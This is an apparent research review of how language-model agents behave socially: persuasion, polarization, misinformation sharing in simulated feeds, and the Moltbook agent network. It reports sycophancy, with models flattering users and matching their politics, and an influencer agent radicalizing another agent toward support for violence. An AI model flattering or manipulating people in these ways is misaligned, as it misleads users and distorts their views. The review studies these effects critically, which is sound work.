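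In the research task, agents spent 56% longer after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, and visited 16% more websites. In the coding task, they finished in about half the time and made larger revisions. The results look less striking next to those of agents that had no conversation:

| Average | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
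| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time spent coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

On most of these measures, agents worked much the same after a persuasive conversation as after no conversation, but differently after a neutral one. Jeong and colleagues attribute the differences to persuasion, but something about the neutral conversations may have caused them instead.

If persuasion were the cause, agents that were easier to persuade should also have changed their behaviour more. Jeong and colleagues compared combinations of persona and tactic and found no reliable relationship between the two. They did find an effect when they skipped the conversation and told agents, just before the task, that they believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents told that they believed it made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they disbelieved it. Telling an agent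 what it believes can therefore affect its unrelated work, but the evidence that persuasion does so is weak.

### Persuasion or flattery?

Some apparent changes of mind look more like flattery than persuasion. In one debate about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, Llama 3.3 70B came to completely support the claim that watermelons grow in their stomachs. It explained that the statement could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a humorous exaggeration, so it agreed with the claim without accepting it as true. Bozdag and colleagues also found that agreement with false claims tended to drop when they reminded the model of the original claim and asked for its final opinion.

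Agents also change their stated views when nobody uses a persuasive tactic. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 nano switched sides and stayed there 52% of the time without a tactic, compared with 69% when the argument cited an authority. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 87% without a tactic and at most 81% with one. These switches could be flattery, or the model may have had no stable view. Either way, counting every switch as persuasion would greatly exaggerate the effect of the arguments.

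A tendency to please others doesn't fully explain why models change their answers, though. When models in the debates expressed support for a false answer, they apparently also chose it 64% to 78% of the time in a multiple-choice question that included the correct answer. In the peer study, both models gave more weight to the better explanation, even when the explanations were swapped so that it appeared as their own. A judge that only tried to please its peer would have adopted whatever the peer said.

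A cleaner test would use an argument that conflicts with what the persuader seems to want. For example, a user could say they hope the agent will keep its current view, then show it strong evidence against that view. If the agent changed its mind anyway, it would not be doing so to please the user.

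## Do agents take up partisan and extreme views as people do?

In simulations, AI agents become more extreme when another agent pushes them, and they sort themselves into political camps. How partisan they become depends heavily on how researchers describe the characters the agents play. Few of these experiments include people, but in the most direct comparison, party labels influenced language models more than they influenced human readers.

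### Beliefs an agent already holds

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could make another more extreme. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The target played one of 3,309 respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Its prompt gave details such as the person's age, job, religion, trust in other people and political views.

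The other agent, the influencer, first chatted with the target to find a belief that mattered to the target, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The target then picked the statement that resonated with it least from a list of ten trivial preferences, such as tea being more relaxing than coffee. In separate 30-turn conversations, the influencer pushed the target to become more extreme about one of the two beliefs. In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

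Every five turns, the researchers asked the target about the belief:

- how important it was
- how warmly the target felt towards its supporters and its opponents, each from 0 to 100 (the gap between the two ratings measures affective polarization)
- how much money the target would give each month to support it
- how many hours a week the target would spend on it
- whether the target would join a protest for it that might turn violent
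- whether the target would go to war to defend it

The influencer raised all six measures compared with the control, even for the trivial belief. But support for violent protest rose only slightly, and only after about ten turns.

The increases were larger for the belief that the target already held. Seckin and colleagues measured this with a difference-in-differences:

Δ = (R_push − R_control) − (P_push − P_control)

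Here R is the target's score on the important belief and P is its score on the unimportant one. In an invented example, the gap in warmth for the important belief is 70 points after a push and 50 after a neutral chat, an increase of 20. For the unimportant belief, the gaps are 25 and 15, an increase of 10, so Δ = 20 − 10 = 10. Subtracting the neutral-chat gap corrects for the target caring more about the important belief to begin with. Δ was positive for all six measures and grew during the conversation.

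However, the two kinds of belief differed in subject as well as importance. It is easier to imagine someone giving time or money to a cause connected with work or family hardship than to the idea that morning showers are better. A cleaner test would be to push the same belief on targets who care about it a lot and targets who care little.

The influencer's instructions may also have affected the answers. In them, the influencer would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, while in the control version it would spend no time or money. Some targets may have copied figures that their partner mentioned. But copying can't easily explain the greater willingness to go to war, which wasn't in the instructions, or the larger effect on important beliefs, since the influencer had the same figures for less important ones.

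Pushing an important belief also raised answers about a related one, while answers about the trivial belief stayed low. In one example of related beliefs, a target that valued retirement also believed that quieter evenings make family life more peaceful. Seckin and colleagues see this pattern as evidence against flattery or a general drift towards higher numbers. It does count against general drift, but an agent flattering its partner might also show enthusiasm for a statement so close to the one its partner had praised.

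The researchers tried eight versions of the influencer, including ones that used flattery, emotional support or unverified claims. All of them had more effect than the control, but none was best on every measure. Most measures rose quickly, then levelled off or fell.

A replication with another small model, Qwen3 8B, gave similar results. Both models were playing characters. The study had no human participants, partly because trying to make people more extreme would raise serious ethical problems. Seckin and colleagues stress that AI agents "are not models of humans".

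Seckin and colleagues cite research showing that people are often most receptive to messages that fit their existing beliefs. But in the British conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimated effect of the most persuasive AI was larger for people who initially disagreed than for people in general. That study used an agreement scale, on which opponents have more room to move, whereas Seckin and colleagues measured how strongly a supporter feels.

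The effect of agreement also depends on who agrees. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people's affective polarization was about 6 points lower when someone from the other party agreed with them than when someone from their own party did. Agreement from an unexpected source can therefore make people less hostile. The agent experiment doesn't show whether agents react the same way, because its influencer had no party.

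### The same words under another name

People can give a party's endorsement more weight than a policy's content. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, compared this effect in people and models by repeating an Austrian experiment. In the original, ten people judged whether 200 statements from party manifestos were positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The statements appeared with a randomly chosen party name or none. The researchers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

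Only the labels of the parties furthest to the left and right affected people's ratings, while the centre-left and centre-right labels had no clear effect. The Green label raised the probability of a "positive" rating by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 points for the models. The centre-left label also had a clear effect on the models' ratings.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. In an analysis that didn't adjust for differences between statements, the Green label raised the models' positive ratings by only 13.9 points. Using the label may have been reasonable, because a phrase such as "a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and knowing which party wrote it helps a reader work out what it means.

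Country labels can matter even more, at least for some models. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics. Each model rated every text ten times, each time with a different stated author or none, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When no author was stated, average agreement was generally above 90%.

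Attributing the texts to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop, about 6 points, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, while Grok 2's fell by 14 and that of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 3. For texts about the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when they were attributed to a Chinese author.

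In one example, DeepSeek gave a text supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The score seems to have depended on whether the view suited the speaker, rather than on distrust of the speaker. The study had no human participants.

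When models play partisans, they favour their persona's side. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) showed personas identical posts under the names of Pedro Sánchez, Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal, who lead Spain's main centre-left, centre-right and radical-right parties, respectively. Left-wing personas marked down posts under Sánchez's name the least and those under Abascal's the most. Right-wing personas marked down posts under Feijóo's name the least and those under Sánchez's the most. The prompt for rating the posts didn't include the persona's position on the left–right scale, so the models must have inferred these loyalties from other details.

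Models also adjust to the politics of the person asking. According to La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, all 21 models in a Brazilian study shifted their answers towards the user's views. The shift isn't always symmetrical. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a hint that the questioner worked for a Republican-leaning institution changed models' answers considerably, while a hint of a Democratic-leaning one made little difference compared with a neutral academic. An agent that sounds partisan may therefore be matching its user's views, as in the cases of flattery described earlier.

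### Do partisan personas exaggerate real partisans?

Agents given partisan personas can be more hostile than the people they represent. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put agents with survey-based personas on a simulated social network, mainly using GPT-4o mini. Agents with full personas showed a larger gap in warmth between their own party and the other than voters did in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey.

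When the researchers removed the personas' statements about how the person felt towards each party, the gap fell to the human level. Removing more made the agents less partisan than real voters. The exaggeration therefore came largely from the persona prompt, and a researcher could produce more or less polarization than exists among people by changing a few lines. The model itself also contributed, since agents based on Republicans were more reluctant to follow opponents than those based on Democrats, even when the personas didn't mention party or voting history.

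People also caricature their opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats estimated Republicans' environmental attitudes at 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Republicans rated their own at 3.73. Republicans estimated Democrats' attitudes much more accurately, at 3.96 compared with an actual 4.15. Models' caricatures may come partly from learning from what people write about their opponents.

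### A simulated election

Personas can also have almost no effect. In *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026), 16 voter agents and two candidates posted, replied and voted on an imitation of Twitter. The voters ran on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another agent invented news events, including scandals about the leading candidate.

Each voter's background consisted of scores from −100 to 100 for six political attitudes and several personality traits. Although the candidates had nearly opposite backgrounds, the average similarity between voters and the candidates they chose stayed close to zero, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Real voters usually back a candidate who shares their politics. A list of numbers may be a weaker cue than a sentence about disliking the other party. However, Bao cautions that 11 simulations are too few to settle whether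 backgrounds affected votes.

The agents also didn't form ordinary echo chambers. They replied more often to agents with different backgrounds than to those with similar ones. But they all saw the same feed, so they had less opportunity to separate than users of a personalised platform.

Another language model labelled the agents' messages with 25 persuasion techniques, assigning 125,254 labels. Appeals to credibility, emotion and logic were the most common. These labels show how agents tried to persuade one another, not whether they succeeded. Some simulations gave a clearer sign of influence. Without anyone having planned it, agents began demanding "ink", apparently meaning signed, written policies, and "no ink, no vote" became a rallying cry. Agents with little attachment to their assigned politics could still pick up a slogan from one another.

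### A thousand agents form political camps

In the largest of these experiments on political camps, agents did form echo chambers. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, built networks of 1,000 agents that discussed party loyalty, gun control or an abortion ban. The main experiments used GPT-3.5, and tests with newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave similar results.

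The agents had no personal backgrounds. Each started at a random position on a five-step scale from left to right, and 40% started neutral. In every round, each agent wrote reasons for its current view, decided whether to talk to an existing contact or a stranger, and tried to persuade its partner. Agents then read messages from their contacts and updated their views.

By the end, the share of neutral agents had fallen to 22.5% on party loyalty, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Agents increasingly talked to others on their own side, until these exchanges made up between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total. Agents whose like-minded contacts held stronger views tended to become more extreme themselves. Contact with opponents sometimes had the same effect, but some of those estimates rest on as few as 22 exchanges.

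The two camps seem to have stayed apart because the agents chose their own contacts. When Piao and colleagues used random or fixed networks instead, one side came to dominate. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and likewise found that they could end in indifference, polarization or consensus.

The left-wing camps were larger at first, because right-wing agents sometimes moved left even after talking to someone who agreed with them. When agents had to check that their answers matched their assigned views, the camps became more even in size but didn't disappear. Political opinions in Zou's communities, however, often drifted right.

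An earlier version of Piao and colleagues' study called the result "human-like polarization", but the published title doesn't include the phrase. The study had no human participants, and the published version says the match with real behaviour still needs testing. A 2023 study of people by Nyhan and colleagues, which Piao and colleagues cite, also gives reason for caution. It found that like-minded sources on Facebook were "prevalent but not polarizing".

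To test ways of reducing polarization, the researchers changed an already divided network for its last few rounds. Their score is

s = m + 2e,

where m is the share of agents with moderate views on either side and e is the share with strong views. If 40% are moderate and 20% hold strong views, s = 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The maximum is 2, which a network also reaches if everyone strongly supports the same party. A lower score therefore means that agents have moved towards neutral, not necessarily that the two sides agree more.

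| Change to the network | Approximate fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Telling agents to be open to other views | 0.15 (11.8%) |
| Adding influential agents that post neutral messages | 0.11 (8.8%) |
| Pairing agents at random | 0.04 |
| Showing agents only messages from moderate opponents | 0.02 |
| Telling agents to seek out different views | 0.01 |

Telling agents to seek out different views did little because their networks had already settled. Directly instructing them how to respond to persuasion worked best. Whoever runs an agent can add such an instruction to its prompt, which a social media company can't do with its users.

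Changes to the platform also brought modest improvements at best in another simulation, described in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025). Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij tested six changes on a network of GPT-4o agents, including promoting diverse viewpoints and hiding follower counts. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but brought extreme content to the top.

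## Do agents share false and emotional stories as people do?

When researchers put false news into a simulated social network, the agents mostly ignored it. In the 2018 study of retweets, false rumours reached more people on Twitter than true ones. But the simulated agents shared very little of anything, and other experiments show that small changes to a feed can greatly increase agents' activity. Agents that have to retell a story, instead of choosing whether to share it, sometimes favour the same negative and threatening details as people.

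### False news in a simulated feed

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network like Twitter with agents running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Each run began with 50 agents and lasted 40 steps. Every agent had a persona with details such as age, education, hobbies and politics. By default, its feed showed up to 15 posts from accounts it followed and 10 from other accounts, mostly newest first, with counts of likes, shares and comments. About one news post in ten was a false story from the database of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and the rest came from major news outlets.

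At each step, the model received the persona, some memories of earlier interactions and the feed, and returned a list of actions. In the version without fact-checking, an agent could like, share, comment on or ignore a post, but it couldn't flag one as false. The prompt also told agents to feel free to share information that seemed "surprising or novel". If anything, this instruction encouraged the kind of sharing that may have helped false rumours spread on Twitter.

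The false stories still did badly:

| Model | Posts (true / false) | Shares (true / false) | Likes (true / false) | Comments (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 450 / 50 | 84 / 2 | 69 / 1 | 193 / 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 378 / 42 | 55 / 2 | 583 / 4 | 482 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 378 / 42 | 14 / 0 | 2,478 / 32 | 3,968 / 117 |

These totals exaggerate the gap, because there were nine times as many true posts as false ones. If the agents had shared both at the same rate, they would have shared false posts about 17 times across the three runs, but they did so only four times. They also gave false posts fewer likes and comments per post than true ones. The agents therefore did prefer the true posts, but there were too few shares to show how far or how fast a false story would travel.

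Liu and colleagues also had 204 people and 204 agents with matching personas react to the same posts, a tenth of which were false. People shared slightly more and agents commented slightly more, though only the difference in sharing was statistically significant. The published comparison doesn't separate true posts from false ones, so we don't know whether people shared more of the false stories than the agents did.

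In a separate simulation, 161 agents could share or flag posts. They shared posts 1,382 times and flagged them 1,126 times. Only 22% of the reasons they gave for flagging concerned misinformation, while 49% concerned the value of the information. About 13% of the explanations for flagging were positive in tone, so agents' stated reasons may be a poor guide to why they act.

### Why did the agents hold back?

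Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Agents may share only what they are confident is true, and may be less confident about false stories. Or safety training may have made the models reluctant to spread anything uncertain or harmful. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites earlier work which found that language models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information. This gives some support to a cause within the models.

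The choice of stories may also have affected the results. The researchers favoured popular, non-political stories when collecting true articles, whereas NewsGuard tracks widespread false narratives, many of which are presumably political. The agents may just have been avoiding controversy. They also can't have recognised all the true stories from memory, because those articles appeared in January and February 2025 and the experiment used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Any confidence it had in them must have come from how plausible they looked.

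To separate these explanations, researchers could ask each model in a separate conversation how likely it thinks each story is to be true. If agents decide what to share by how confident they are that it is true, they should share implausible true stories as rarely as false ones, and convincing false stories as often as true ones. If safety training is responsible, agents should share harmful claims less often than harmless ones they find equally believable, and a version of the same model without that training should share more harmful claims. Matching true and false stories by topic would show whether the agents were avoiding politics.

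### Sharing only what one believes

The agents in MOSAIC were playing people, so their behaviour also depends on what models assume about people. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested these assumptions against three surveys with 1,571 participants in total. Participants had rated how strongly they believed several false claims, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals", and how willing they were to share them. A range of models were given each participant's profile and answered the same questions as that person, with separate prompts for belief and sharing.

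The models matched the overall spread of people's answers reasonably well, but their willingness to share a claim was much more closely correlated with belief in it than people's was. The table gives this rank correlation, where 1 means that stronger belief always goes with more willingness to share. It also gives the proportion of the variation in willingness to share that the profiles could predict.

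| Survey | Belief–sharing correlation (people / models) | Variation in sharing predicted by profile (people / models) |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, US, 2023 | 0.61 / 0.93 | 19% / 86% |
| Climate change, US, 2025 | 0.42 / 0.96 | 21% / 75% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea, 2020 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 4% / 58% |

Part of this gap may come from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before calculating these figures. Averaging reduces random variation, so a single model would probably look less regular.

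Averaging can't so easily explain which details the models relied on. They exaggerated the influence of trust in science, political leaning and social media use. They largely ignored participants' personal networks, meaning the people each participant discusses things with, what those people are like and how they are connected. Information about these networks helped predict both belief and sharing among the human participants in all three surveys, but removing it made little or no difference for the models.

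Choi and colleagues examined more than 42,000 of the models' written explanations and found frequent references to attitudes such as trust in science but few to personal networks. The same attitudes often appeared alongside misinformation in a public collection of training data. Models may therefore be repeating the best-known explanations for why people fall for false claims, although this evidence doesn't establish the cause.

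These results suggest another reason for the low sharing in MOSAIC. In the headline experiments described earlier, people often shared false stories because they weren't thinking about accuracy. A model that simulates people as sharing only what they believe would reproduce little of that sharing, even if it had no tendency of its own to avoid spreading falsehoods.

### Which details survive a retelling

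Agents often summarise what they read, and a summary, unlike a shared post, can change a story. Psychologists study such changes with experiments called transmission chains, in which each person retells the previous person's version, as in the telephone game. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, people pass on negative information more than positive, social information more than non-social, and details that fit stereotypes more than details that don't.

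The details that survive when people retell a story don't always make them more willing to share it. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, had 1,080 British participants retell short stories in chains of three, and asked another 1,200 whether they would share the same stories online. Stories with a negative detail did better than neutral versions in both experiments. Threatening details helped only in the retellings. Disgusting details didn't help in either, and people were slightly less willing to share them anonymously. So an agent that preserves threats in its summaries might not choose to share a threatening post.

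Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT stories from five earlier human studies. It summarised each story, then its own summary, and so on for three steps. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people:

- Threats: it kept warnings about a product, such as a shoe strap that could cause sprained ankles, about 52 percentage points more often than other statements.
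- Social information: it kept a student's affair with a professor and similar details about 32 points more often than details such as the weather.
- Negative events: it kept unpleasant events on a flight, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, about 12 points more often than pleasant ones, such as an upgrade to business class.
- Gender stereotypes: it kept details that fitted them about 6 points more often than details that didn't.

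ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous events negatively, as people do. For example, a man who "takes" an old woman's bag could be helping or robbing her. But ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypes from the first summary onward, while people had at first kept more of the details that contradicted them. The experiment used one early model, one prompt and only five chains per story, so newer models may behave differently.

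### Emotional stories lose their heat

A newer model toned down emotional stories. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, retell texts in chains of 100 steps. At each step, they told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One test used social media posts about changing jobs, written with different levels of emotion. On a scale from 1 to 7, average emotional intensity fell from 6.75 to 3.65 for the most intense post and from 5.05 to 1.50 for the next most intense.

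Another test used five posts that each expressed a different emotion. After 100 retellings, the model rewrote the text once more for a human reader. The table shows how often another language model still identified the original emotion as the main one:

| Original emotion | After 100 retellings | After the rewrite for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
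| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety. Anger and anxiety persisted while agents wrote for one another, but often turned into hope in the version for people. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model equated being helpful to a person with being positive. A human reader of the final version could therefore underestimate how much anger circulated among the agents.

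These findings don't directly contradict the ones for ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT experiment, negative and positive details competed for space in a summary, whereas here each emotional post was passed on by itself. A summary can keep an alarming fact but describe it more calmly. Anxiety also survived the retelling, which fits ChatGPT's preference for threatening details. But neither experiment had people retell the same stories for comparison, and the posts about changing jobs weren't false news.

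Agents may also have weaker emotional reactions. In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people and 200 agents how they would respond to situations such as being left out of a party. The questions included how angry they would feel and whether they would want revenge. The agents' ratings varied less than people's and were less often extreme. If outrage leads people to share a story, agents with milder reactions might share it less often, although this experiment didn't test sharing.

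Retelling can also make a doubtful claim sound more certain. In another test by Ghafouri and Ferrara, a news article kept about 9 of its 26 tracked details after 100 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. People who read retold texts found them more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. A false rumour first labelled unconfirmed might therefore reach readers without that label.

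### Personas that distort the news

A persona can greatly affect how much of a story's information an agent keeps when retelling it. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play one of 21 characters and put each of ten news articles through a chain of 30 rewrites. After every rewrite, another model checked whether the text still contained the answers to ten factual questions. The score is the number of missing or wrong answers, averaged over the chain.

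The "young parent" persona scored worst, at 5.5 out of 10. Religious leaders, lifestyle influencers and politically biased characters also lost many facts. Medical experts, investigative journalists and a neutral news agency averaged below 2. When the researchers mixed the personas at random, 85% of chains scored above 3, compared with 31% of chains with a single persona. Each mixed chain had 30 rewriters drawn from 21 personas, so it almost certainly included several that lost many facts, and later rewriters worked from those reduced versions.

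Maurya and colleagues label scores above 3 "propaganda", but their measure counts a missing fact the same way as a false one, so a short, accurate summary could be labelled propaganda. The agents also had to rewrite every article and pass it on. The experiment therefore shows that personas affect accuracy, but not whether agents would have chosen to spread the distorted versions.

### Cautious about falsehoods, open to cues

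An agent can avoid sharing claims it recognises as false and still be easily swayed by how a post is presented. The model can compare a claim with what it learned in training, but a picture, a famous name or a place at the top of the feed contains no claim to reject. Safety training that discourages spreading falsehoods may therefore do little against such cues, just as it didn't stop agents from choosing highlighted products.

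*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that can read images, using political news that fact-checkers had rated. Adding a picture raised resharing by 14.5% for false stories and 5.3% for true ones. Claude 3 Haiku was the least affected by pictures with false stories. Models given personas with "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy) reshared more false news, while those given Republican personas were less sensitive to whether a story was true.

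Position in the feed had a much larger effect in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, by Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026). The study put 13,835 agents running GPT-4o mini on a simulated Twitter, each with a feed of 40 real posts per step. The posts added in the experiment were from reliable news outlets, so the results concern attention to news in general and not false news. The table shows what share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows involved news:

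| Feed | Share of actions involving news |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 7.6% |
| The same two posts under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| The same two posts at or near the top | 40.8% |

Moving the two posts up the feed made agents engage with news about seven times as often as leaving them at random positions, while the largest gap between agents with different levels of education was only about 20%. Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news with an earlier experiment on people and found similar results, but they had no such comparison for celebrity names or position. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, so it isn't clear that agents are more sensitive to position.

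The simulator's rules therefore seem to strongly influence how much agents share overall. MOSAIC's own results support this. When an automated fact-checker reviewed some of the posts, GPT-4o agents shared true posts 752 times instead of 84, although there were fewer true posts to share. They also shared false posts 31 times instead of 2. Liu and colleagues think that uncertain agents hold back and that fact-checking reassures them. But the prompt for this version also left out the advice about sharing surprising information. Removing false news can't explain the increase in the run with Claude, where shares of true posts rose from 55 to 571 even though the fact-checker didn't correctly identify any false posts.

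The agents' preference for true posts was more stable than the amount they shared. With or without the fact-checker, GPT-4o agents shared the average false post less than half as often as the average true one. This suggests that the preference comes from the model or the choice of stories, though personas can strengthen or weaken it. In the fact-checked runs with Claude and DeepSeek, however, agents initially interacted more with false posts than with true ones before the pattern reversed.

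## What happened when agents had social networks of their own?

In the simulated feeds, researchers chose the agents, the posts and the rules. Chirper.ai, which resembles Twitter, and Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, are public websites that came closer to a natural setting. Agents on both sites returned to the same themes on a huge scale. The evidence that they adopted each other's ideas is weaker, particularly on Moltbook, where people were responsible for an unknown share of the posts.

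### How agents joined and posted

Chirper.ai is the older site. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied about 32,000 agents that wrote 7 million English posts there between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory (a short character description) and then acted without further human input. At each step, the model received a record of the agent's past actions and selected the next one, such as posting, replying, searching, liking a post or following another agent.

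Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent took part. Its owner installed an add-on for Moltbook and verified the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then repeatedly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed its steps, which were to read the feed and perhaps comment on a post or write a new one. It did this about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

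Moltbook grew quickly, but most of its active agents soon stopped posting. Over the first 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts by about 121,000 agents, along with 6.7 million comments. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the period ended. Meta bought the site in March 2026 (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). In April it listed more than 200,000 verified agents and 15 million comments, but these cumulative totals don't show how many agents were still posting.

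### Who was writing on Moltbook?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says Moltbook has more than two million agents and treats the site as having no human users. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both points. Researchers at the security company Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent. People could also post through Moltbook's programming interface, according to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of security risks on the site. The study found two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes.

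Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that no owners were running agents in bulk, because they found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to a single agent. But one person can open many X accounts. At least half of the accounts they found had no followers, and 98.8% still had the default profile picture. The two counts also cover different groups, because most of the 1.5 million registered agents apparently never posted anything.

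Other evidence points clearly to bulk operators. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. The largest operation posted one identical text 2,411 times under 136 names.

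To separate human from automated activity, Li used the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who prompts an agent from time to time should make the intervals irregular. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify.

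However, irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is involved. A program that posts at random moments scores about 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99 of them, but typical gaps of under four minutes. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could manage. Li's measure differs in counting only posts, but Moltbook's change of schedule would distort it too. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then every half hour for another five would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced.

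Li mainly checked the method against an outage, after which every agent needed new login details. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were operating them. But Li also writes that scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no manual help, which contradicts that account. In addition, an owner who promptly reconnects an agent may not have written its posts, and posts at regular intervals may still follow an owner's script.

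Within days, Moltbook accounts were claiming to be conscious, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such themes to their earliest known posts, and none came from an agent with clearly regular timing. These themes therefore can't show that agents invent and spread ideas without human help, although much of the press coverage presented them as the agents' own ideas. Agents may still have taken them up after a person introduced them.

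### Many comments, few conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of Moltbook posts received no comments. When posts did receive comments, the first often came within a minute, but in 85.6% of these threads no comment received a reply. The table compares Moltbook with human platforms, using figures from Zerhoudi and colleagues and, for direct replies, from *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). The comparisons are approximate because the human figures come from earlier studies.

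| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply directly to the post | 94.7% | About 60% on Reddit |
| Threads in which the post's author comments | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Interactions that go both ways | 3.3% | 30–60% in online communities |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% on Reddit |

The longest exchange researchers found depended on how they collected the comments. Zhang and colleagues found no chain deeper than four levels, while Zerhoudi and colleagues, who went back to thousands of busy threads, found one 47 levels deep. Long exchanges were very rare in both datasets.

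These patterns may be due more to Moltbook than to language models. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for agents to answer comments on their own posts. On Chirper.ai, where agents chose whom to follow, 42.8% of follows were mutual, a rate Hashemi and Macy describe as similar to that of human networks. Following an account takes less effort than answering it, so the two figures aren't equivalent, but the Chirper.ai result shows that agents don't always ignore one another.

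Attention on Moltbook was also unequal. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, while 1% of agents collected 43.5% of all upvotes on posts. Li cites an analysis that found attention more unequal there than on Twitter and YouTube.

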